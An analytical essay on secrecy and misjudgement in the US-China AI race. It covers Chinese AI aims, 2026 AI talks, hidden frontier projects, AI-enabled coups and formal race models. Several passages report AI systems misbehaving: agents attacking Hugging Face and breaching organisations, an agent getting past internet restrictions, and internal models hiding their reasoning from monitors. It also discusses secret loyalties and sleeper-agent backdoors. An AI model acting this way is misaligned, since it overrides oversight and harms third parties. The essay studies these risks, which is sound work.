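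In 2003, analysts wrongly believed that Iraq had banned weapons, partly because they had missed its earlier nuclear programme and did not want to miss another. Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and kept too few records to prove it. Saddam Hussein also seems to have wanted Iran to stay unsure about what he had. American officials relied too heavily on weak evidence, such as a defector's invented account of mobile germ factories and some aluminium tubes that Iraq had bought for rockets. When inspectors found nothing, some officials concluded that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. The invasion and the conflict that followed killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

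The same governments made opposite mistakes about Iraq twelve years apart. Its behaviour was a poor guide both times, because it resisted inspectors when it had a programme and again when it had almost nothing left to find. The theory of preventive war explains why a government might attack under such uncertainty, but in 2003 officials also overstated how much they knew.

Similar mistakes are possible with AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's abilities and intentions. American beliefs about China already reflect some of this uncertainty.

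### Do China's leaders want superintelligence?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis in 2025, describes this criticism and adds that an American project might start the race it was meant to answer. This would repeat the German case but end worse, since China has far more means to respond than Germany had in 1944.

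A 2017 government plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services. Neither plan commits the state to a crash programme for superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, said China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators can render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence" or as "general-purpose AI", which might mean only a good chatbot. Analysts can therefore read the statement as a bid for AGI or as ordinary industrial policy, depending on which they want to find.

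The state's published spending fits the industrial reading better. In 2024 it created a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In 2025 it announced a venture fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other fields, such as quantum computing and hydrogen storage. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would presumably concentrate its money on a few enormous data centres instead of spreading it across these fields. Published budgets are limited evidence, though, since the appropriations that paid for the Manhattan Project did not reveal it.

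Some Chinese companies do declare larger aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as a goal in 2025. The state has plenty of power over both companies, so its tolerance of these aims is some evidence of its own attitude, but it doesn't show that party leaders share them. American founders declared similar aims for years while most of their government paid little attention.

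Specialists who read Chinese sources disagree about what China's leaders want from AI. Mateusz concludes that, as of early 2025, the party had not stated a clear view on whether to seek AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage, and that AI was one major priority among many. On this account, its leaders mostly want particular applications, but they also want China to lead in AI and gain economic, political and military strength from it. That is a serious ambition, but much less than seeking to control the world. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET have argued since 2022 that Chinese scientists and state institutes are pursuing general AI by several routes, including brain-inspired research. If they are right, foreigners who watch only large language models may miss the most important work. Much of their evidence comes from scientific papers and public statements, so on their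 account the ambition is largely in the open for anyone who reads Chinese.

### The secret chip machine

The clearest recent case of Chinese strategic concealment in this field concerns a chipmaking machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light to print the finest circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. The United States had pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block such sales.

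Unnamed sources told Reuters that recruits from ASML received identity cards under false names. One veteran recognised former colleagues inside the laboratory and had to call them by their aliases. Huawei coordinates a network of firms and state institutes involving thousands of engineers, but it keeps its teams apart so that each knows little about the others' work. Intermediary companies sometimes disguise who is buying second-hand parts. The arrangements resemble those of the Manhattan Project, a comparison that people close to the work also made.

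The team finished the prototype in early 2025. That April, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about how long a useful machine will take. When Reuters reported on the prototype that December, it could generate the light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML built its own prototype in 2001, and the resulting chips did not reach the market until 2019. A later Reuters article still described the Chinese machine as years from production.

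China had announced its goal of making its own advanced chips, but it hid the project and its progress. Export controls alone would be a good reason for the secrecy, because American officials could try to stop sales to the team if they knew which parts it was buying and from whom. The case therefore supports the claims that China can hide a large technical project for years and that a rival's restrictions give it a motive to do so. It provides little evidence about superintelligence, because a country would want such chips for phones, missiles and ordinary AI anyway.

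Chinese orders for foreign chips are another clue. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that few had ordered it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his explanation that China is trying to develop its own technology and is probably many years behind. Leaders who thought superintelligence was two years away would surely want every good chip they could buy, whoever made it. China's leaders seem to care more about not depending on America. But orders understate how much computing power Chinese organisations use, because they can also rent it in other countries, a practice the American government had just restricted.

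Bessent's estimate also supports his own government's policy, so it deserves some caution. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks America is ahead in AI but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both could be right, since McGuire is talking about AI and Bessent about chips.

The public evidence supports the view that China aims to lead in AI and to make the necessary hardware at home, but it does not establish that the state has a project to reach superintelligence first. A secret project remains possible, and the chip machine makes it somewhat more plausible that China could hide one for a while. But a government that treated this possibility as a finding would repeat the reasoning used about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

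### What did Deng mean by "hide and bide"?

People who suspect a hidden Chinese plan often cite Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, as foreign governments imposed sanctions and communist governments fell in Europe, Deng used the phrase *taoguang yanghui* in his advice to colleagues. Its parts mean roughly "hide the light" and "nurture obscurity". The usual English version is "hide our capabilities and bide our time", which sounds like a plan for concealment followed by an attack.

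Chinese diplomats and many scholars object to this translation. In classical use the phrase could describe an official who withdrew from public life in bad times, and they understand Deng to have meant that China should keep a low profile, avoid claiming leadership and repair its economy. Rush Doshi, an American scholar who later worked in the Biden White House, instead argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that the phrase summed up a strategy for quietly weakening American influence while the United States was much stronger than China. He expected China to change course as the gap closed.

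Both sides can cite Deng's remark in 1992 that China would become a sizeable political power only if it kept a low profile for some more years. The advice was therefore temporary, as Doshi would expect. But poor countries commonly hope to become influential, and most don't plan to deceive anyone about it. The dispute is about what China would do with power once it had it, and a four-character phrase isn't enough evidence to settle that.

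The phrase is an even weaker guide to China's AI aims. Hu Jintao modified Deng's formula in 2009 to give more weight to taking action, and Xi Jinping has spoken of striving for achievement since 2013. In its 2017 AI plan, China publicly stated its aim to lead by 2030. A believer in the hidden plan can answer that China now feels strong enough to be open, or that it discloses its economic aims to hide its military ones. But if both secrecy and openness are taken as proof of the plan, nothing China does could count against the theory. A more useful version would predict, for example, that Chinese laboratories will stop releasing their best models as they approach the lead.

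### Who benefits from AI "for all"?

In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI that benefits humanity and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI, and a year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Chinese companies have also released many strong models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek released R1 this way in January 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use.

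These offers may be genuine. A hospital in Kenya can run an open model without paying an American company or sending it patients' records, and it can keep running the model even if relations with China worsen. Many developing countries do want a larger voice in rules that rich countries would otherwise write. China was also a poor country within living memory, so its leaders may sincerely sympathise with these countries.

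The same facts can also be read as strategic. A state that is behind gains by offering a free alternative to its rival's main product. Foreign developers who build on Chinese models will know Chinese tools best, and may later buy Chinese chips and cloud services. The principle that all countries have an equal right to develop AI also suits a country under export controls. If China gives money and expertise to a new international body, it will have influence over what that body recommends.

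American leaders make a similar claim with less talk of equality. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said American leadership in AI opened extraordinary opportunities for prosperity for people around the world. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported that he also rejected any "globalist" regulation of it. Anthropic's Amodei, as quoted by Mateusz, has suggested that democracies should share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy".

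This too can be read benignly. American companies sell or give AI services to people in most of the world, and someone who thinks democracies are less likely to abuse power has a public-spirited reason to want democracies ahead. Mateusz separates the claim that America can win from the claim that American dominance would be good, and notes that advocates of racing tend to assume both. Those who sincerely believe the second claim are not pretending to be benevolent.

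On a strategic reading, a promise of worldwide benefits makes dominance easier for other countries to accept and regulation harder to defend at home. In 2023 Altman warned senators that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". This argument, which may be correct, presents a company's interest in light regulation as a national interest.

Both countries mostly share AI in ways that lose them little or benefit them, so the sharing doesn't show whether either is sincere. China gives away models while it hides its most valuable chipmaking project. The United States sells AI to the world while it restricts exports of advanced chips to China, a country of 1.4 billion people. Each government can give a security reason for what it withholds, and each would probably withhold the same things whether or not it cared about the rest of humanity. Either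 government would give better evidence of sincerity by giving up something it badly wanted, such as a lead it had already won.

### What followed the September agreement

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments held a first official dialogue on AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. After Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments announced that they would continue the talks in November and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

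*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of the talks, which are almost identical except for the name. The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text has "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating over machines that surpass people. He claimed that Xi liked the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Anyone searching official speeches for signs of AI ambition now has to allow for this usage, because an American official who boasts of leading in superintelligence may be referring to existing AI such as chatbots.

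On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences. He expected the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing objected.

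Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi spoke of guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands, according to the same article, so the newer understanding would be broader if both sides accept Bessent's version.

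Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do. For example, an officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's choice of target is formally involved in the decision but may have little real control over it.

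The incident channel is unfinished as well. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He also thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

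The two governments set the second round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi also expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

These talks could reduce the risk that one government mistakes an accident for an attack, but they would do much less to expose a hidden project. A state that reports an incident may have to reveal that it has a system capable of causing one, so it has least reason to report when the system is secret. Sharing methods for testing models before release would have a similar limit, since a government or company may keep its best model for internal use and never release it.

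## Could an advanced AI project be run in secret, and what could its owners do with it?

An advanced AI project may be easiest to hide inside a well-known company that already owns data centres, employs researchers and uses a great deal of electricity, because the project would change little that outsiders can see. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company could go through an intelligence explosion in this way without the public noticing. Its author warns that the essay may not meet readers' standards of rigour, and calls the outcome "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

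### Why a company might stop selling its best model

According to the essay, AI companies in 2025 rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but this will probably change once models can do AI research. A model that does research may be worth most to the company that built it, and selling it would give competitors the same help. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They think the income from selling access to models could quickly look small by comparison.

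Daniel Kokotajlo, in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, guessed at a delay of three to nine months before the public hears of a new capability. Such a delay hides little while progress is slow, but it would hide more if progress sped up. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A company that announced its models four months late would then be about as far ahead of the public as ChatGPT was ahead of GPT-2, an older model that could do little more than write coherent paragraphs.

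One reader of the forum essay objected that it seemed to assume a sudden jump in intelligence. The author replied that progress could look smooth to people inside the company but sudden to outsiders. If a company released models as often as before while its research accelerated, each release would be a bigger step than the last.

### What might give the project away

An intelligence explosion would be expensive, which could make it hard to keep secret because investors like to know what they are funding. The forum essay puts the cost at anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, a range that mostly reflects how little anyone knows, and takes $10–100 billion as its main case. Private investors have funded projects of that size. By the essay's figures, the Channel Tunnel cost $21 billion in today's money and the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost $54 billion. But the tunnel's investors knew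 what they were funding. A stronger argument that secrecy is possible is that a company could raise money for its ordinary business and earn more by selling weaker models, without asking anyone to fund the secret part. A stock market listing would make this a little harder. Anthropic is now listed, so it must publish accounts and describe its main risks, though it doesn't have to publish how its unreleased models perform.

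A project of this scale cannot hide its electricity use or its buildings. The essay includes a satellite picture of a Stargate data centre in which a football field is a small rectangle. However, companies are already building such data centres openly, and a company would finish most of the construction before the explosion began. It could then move chips from customers to research without changing anything visible from above. If it raised the share of its chips used for research from 40% to 60%, its research capacity would grow by half. This would only work for a company that already has large data centres and a public reason for them, since a newcomer would have to explain why it was building one.

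The company might also need customers to train its models. Kokotajlo accepts that secrecy would be difficult if a model had to learn from millions of live conversations. But much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and earns rewards for passing tests, and a company can set many of those tests itself. The reader who objected to the sudden jump also pointed out that slightly worse models are often cheap and good enough, so extra intelligence may bring in little money. That weakens the case for investing in an intelligence explosion, but it also means a company would lose few customers by keeping its best model to itself.

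Employees are a more serious problem for a secret project. In 2018, Google employees exposed Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and protested publicly against Maven, a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Kokotajlo responds that AGI would let a company do its research with fewer people than those projects needed. According to the forum essay, AI workers would also be better than people at keeping secrets, because they have no rights, can't leave the workplace and can have everything they do recorded without objection.

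The essay assumes that AI workers will do as they are told, but events in 2026 make that doubtful. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Even if journalists can't bribe AI workers, those workers may still expose their employer by attacking someone else.

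Even if an employee spoke up and said that a model had massively accelerated the company's research, outsiders might dismiss the claim because they have heard so many exaggerated ones about AI. A reader of the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need documents or examples of the model's work to be convincing. The company could also reply that it had built an impressive but unreliable model and was withholding it for safety, which might be true.

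Foreign spies might learn of the project whatever the company did, and some people argue that governments would then have less reason to want secrecy. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out, but the company could still hide the project from others. Legislators at home might know less about it than a hostile government, as with the Manhattan Project.

The risk of leaks seems to be the strongest of these objections, because the replies to it depend on AI workers being both very capable and very obedient. The argument that a project could stay secret is most convincing when the project lasts a few months and hides how capable its systems are, and much less convincing when it hides its own existence for years.

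### Unreleased models in 2026

Companies were using unreleased models internally well before 2026. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Both delays fit Kokotajlo's range, although he was guessing how long companies take to announce a capability, which they sometimes do before a release. For example, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it the following April, so people outside the company knew about it for months without being able to use it.

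By late 2026 the gap appeared to be wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

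The sources are unnamed, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Employees who want slower development have a reason to stress the danger, and a company that sells AI may not mind people believing that it has an extraordinary unreleased model. But in the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputed the gap. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The report also says that the internal models had yet to reach the point of surpassing people in virtually every field.

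Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI hid that it had stronger models than those it had released. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and OpenAI used an unreleased model to help produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Outsiders therefore knew about the gap and had some idea of what the unreleased models could do, but couldn't test them.

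OpenAI then published internal figures for how well its models predict the next piece of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where the company stood. The figures are log-perplexity scores, where lower means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A later model began solving long-standing mathematical problems after an upgrade, when its score was about 0.76.

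AI companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, and comparable ones from other companies are not available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. OpenAI's disclosure is evidence that it was not trying to conceal its progress in November 2026. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do later, with a larger lead to protect, because the company chose which figure to publish and could stop publishing.

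Pachocki also said that progress had accelerated steeply in 2026, but that OpenAI attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI doing the work. He said AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models, and that a rapid succession of research advances might follow as soon as 2027. If this account is right, an intelligence explosion had not yet begun at OpenAI, and the main incentive for secrecy described in the forum essay had hardly been tested.

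### How long companies took to report incidents

Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the attack on Hugging Face. When the public learns of such an event late, the company may have been unaware of it for part of that time, and only its silence after finding out can be concealment.

The dates in the table come from *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Axios was reporting on OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack by 18 August, so its part in the attack was public by then.

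| Incident in 2026 | Time before the company knew | Time from knowing to telling the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | 7–9 days, until 20 July | At most 29 days for OpenAI's part in the attack, and 37 days for its full report |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests, starting in April | Part of the 3–4 months before 30 July | The rest of those 3–4 months |
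| An OpenAI agent in training got past internet restrictions on 20 September | At most 5 days | At most 5 days, with a report by 25 September |

OpenAI could not have disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack during the first week, because it didn't yet know it was involved. Not knowing shows poor supervision of the agents, which may be more worrying than slow disclosure. The dates for Anthropic's breaches don't show when the company found out, so we can't use them to work out how long it stayed silent. OpenAI reported the September incident quickly, but at about the same time it disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

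A company may delay reporting an incident for reasons other than hidden ambition. Investigators need time to establish what happened, and victims may need time to repair their systems before others learn how to attack them. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. The evidence of strategic concealment would be stronger if a company regularly took longer to report incidents that revealed a new capability than equally complicated incidents that didn't. Three cases are far too few to test for this, and they exclude any incident that a company kept quiet and no victim noticed.

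### How a hidden lead could become power

A company can be far ahead in AI research and still have no power over a government. Davidson and colleagues examine how a small group, or even one person, could use such a lead to stage a coup. They make no claim about how many people would want to stage one. They think the most plausible plotter is someone who wants only moderate power at first, such as an executive who asks an AI adviser how to defeat a new regulation and finds its advice surprisingly effective.

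The relevant kind of AI would surpass human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips to perform 10²³ operations a second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI system needed as much computing as a brain, the company could run between a million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as long as an American employee. These estimates are very uncertain, but even the lowest would give the company the equivalent of about five million extra workers, compared with roughly 20 million full-time researchers worldwide.

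These workers would also remove a limit on power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and employees, who sometimes refuse to obey. In 1973, US president Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations helped turn the public against Nixon. An AI workforce that obeyed only its leader might have carried out the order without anyone else hearing of it.

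Exclusive access to the best AI would be an advantage even if no army or ministry used the developer's systems. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a widely used test of scientific reasoning, so a few companies were already ahead. Access could also narrow within each company once AI did most of the research, because fewer employees would need the strongest model and senior executives could demand it for themselves, citing security or productivity. They might also be able to hide how good it was. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulation requires little disclosure about internal use and mostly applies once a company releases a system.

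An executive might also give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they seemed to serve their users while working for the executive. Davidson and colleagues worry most about loyalties that pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. If the systems that design a company's new models were secretly loyal, they could make the new models loyal too. Governments might eventually buy those models for their armed forces, which would give the executive some control over military force without having to persuade any soldiers. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

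Researchers have demonstrated only a crude version of a secret loyalty. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than understanding a person's interests and pursuing them in situations nobody planned for. Davidson and colleagues say that the deception developers could train into models in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that a company would have found it very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

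Better AI will probably help whoever wants to insert a secret loyalty into a system, but it may help investigators too. Auditors could test the system in a huge number of situations and search its training data for signs of tampering. The danger is greatest if the company that built the system refuses them access, or is so far ahead that the auditors' own AI is much weaker than the system they are examining. Several companies of similar ability could check one another's systems, and a government could buy from more than one.

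Competition might also shrink the lead. Davidson and colleagues note that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. If a hidden model took $9 billion of computing to train, a competitor could match it one year later for $3 billion, or two years later for $1 billion. The owner would have to use the lead quickly or keep extending it, which would be easier if AI research had really become nine times as fast.

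A coup of this kind requires several unlikely things to happen together. Suppose there are five necessary conditions: AI surpasses experts, one company gets far ahead, its leader wants power, the army relies on the company's systems, and nobody detects the plot. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, all five would occur about 3% of the time. But they are not independent. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI would find it easier to make AI systems secretly loyal, and those systems could keep their best work for the leader, making access still more exclusive. The 50% figures are also invented, and nobody has good evidence for real ones. A hidden lead could therefore be very dangerous in the wrong hands, but this argument doesn't establish that anyone is likely to use one for a coup.

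### Too few people to check the AI

A secret project could end badly even if its leaders had no wish to rule anyone. Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest AI could be trusted, and that a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. These people would have to judge whether a system that behaved well was only pretending, and whether a safer design was worth the delay. They would also face more ordinary conflicts of interest, for example when deciding whether the company's lawyers could use the system against people suing the company.

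Kokotajlo compares AI research with building rockets. Rocket engineers have reliable laws of physics and detailed simulations, yet large new rockets still explode in tests. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will learn, so he expects them to make more mistakes. A company can learn from an exploded rocket, but a capable AI system might hide its faults. Mills cites sources who say the most advanced internal models have sometimes concealed their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

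Stix and colleagues suspect that companies examine internal models less thoroughly than public ones. A customer who gets a harmful answer may complain or tell a journalist, which gives the company a commercial reason to fix the problem before release. This incentive is weaker when only employees use the model. Companies also do research with versions that follow every instruction, including harmful ones, because some safeguards make a model less useful. An internal model might also have access to the company's computers and the code for the model's successor, so a fault could do more damage there than in a chatbot. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public evidence about what companies allow in practice.

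Withholding a dangerous model from the public can be the responsible choice, but it also prevents most of the people who could find the model's faults from examining it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some insiders would give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Kokotajlo went further and proposed that a company give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally. He thinks such openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem.

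He also thinks it would make it harder for a small group to seize power. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project essay doubted this, arguing that whoever chooses a superintelligent system's goals holds the power, whether or not others are watching. If the company announced what it had, the government might take over and choose the goals itself. This is a good reason to doubt that publicity alone would distribute power. With publicity, though, outside researchers could still discover that a system was unsafe or secretly loyal to someone before the government or anyone else relied on it.

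A government-run project would still need people who can object. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that a state-run project give its technical staff a formal way to dispute safety decisions, with a representative who argues for them so they can stay anonymous. That might protect someone in a staff of thousands, but if only a few dozen people understood the system, their managers could probably guess who had complained.

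## Does secrecy make a race for advanced AI more dangerous?

A secret project also affects rival developers, who must decide how careful to be without knowing whether they are ahead or behind. In an early mathematical model of an AI race, the danger could be greater when developers did know their positions. Uncertainty may still carry risks, since a developer that fears it is losing may skip safety tests to catch up.

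*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how safely to work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

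According to the abstract, the danger increases the more teams know about one another's capabilities and their own. The full results are more mixed. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams in two different races.

| Race | Chance of disaster if teams know no one's capability, even their own | If each team knows only its own | If each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1, large differences in capability | 0% | 15% | 30% |
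| Enmity of 0.5, small differences in capability | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first race, capabilities range from 0 to 3, and about 44% of the time the weaker team is too far behind to catch up by cutting safety. In the second, they range only from 0 to 0.5. Complete ignorance is safest in both races, but a team normally knows something about its own abilities, so comparing the last two columns is more realistic. Secrecy halves the danger in the first race and increases it in the second.

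### Adding luck to the race

Research involves luck, and the stronger team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a more general model that allows for this. It has two states, and works as follows:

- Each state has a research capability, *x*, that it can't change during the race.
- It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1.
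- Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*.
- The first state's chance of winning is exp(*mk*₁) ÷ (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where exp is the exponential function.

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. If *m* is very large, the better performer always wins, as in the older model.

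A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if either causes a disaster, where *η* is the enmity between them. The first state's expected payoff is *s*₁ × (its chance of winning) + (1 − *η*) × *s*₂ × (its rival's chance of winning), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the chances that the first state and its rival would avoid disaster if they won.

In this example, two equally capable states have an enmity of 1, so the second part of the payoff disappears. The rival has chosen a safety level of 0.9. The first state can match that level or cut its own to 0.5.

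| Decisiveness | Own safety | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

When decisiveness is 1, cutting safety makes the state only slightly more likely to win but much more likely to ruin its victory. When decisiveness is 10, the same cut makes victory almost certain and raises the payoff by 0.04, but it also raises the chance of a disaster from 10% to 49%.

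The rival can make the same calculation and will cut its own safety in response. In this example, neither state gains from a further change once both have a safety of 2 ÷ *m*, capped at 1. At a decisiveness (*m*) of 10, both end up at 0.2. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is 80% and each state's payoff is 0.1, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full safety. At a decisiveness of 1, neither cuts safety.

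### What rivals do with the truth

Those two states knew they were equal. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this public information with private information, where each state knows only its own capability, and with complete ignorance, where neither state knows even its own. As in the older model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

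Learning how far apart they are can make states more or less cautious. If the gap is large, they compete less, because the weaker state can't catch up by taking risks and the stronger one doesn't need to take any. States that discover they are close may cut safety drastically, since a small gain in performance could decide the race. In an extremely decisive race with an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes every precaution, while one that is 0.09 ahead has a safety level of 0.1.

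When states don't know each other's capabilities, each can respond only to its own strength. Strong states assume they are probably ahead and take more care, while weak ones assume they are behind and take more risks. In a very decisive race, a weak state can win only if its rival is also weak, which is rare. If capabilities are spread evenly, both states fall in the bottom tenth of the range only 1% of the time. They are within a tenth of the range of each other 19% of the time, and these close races are the dangerous ones when capabilities are known. Dangerous races are therefore more common when states know each other's capabilities.

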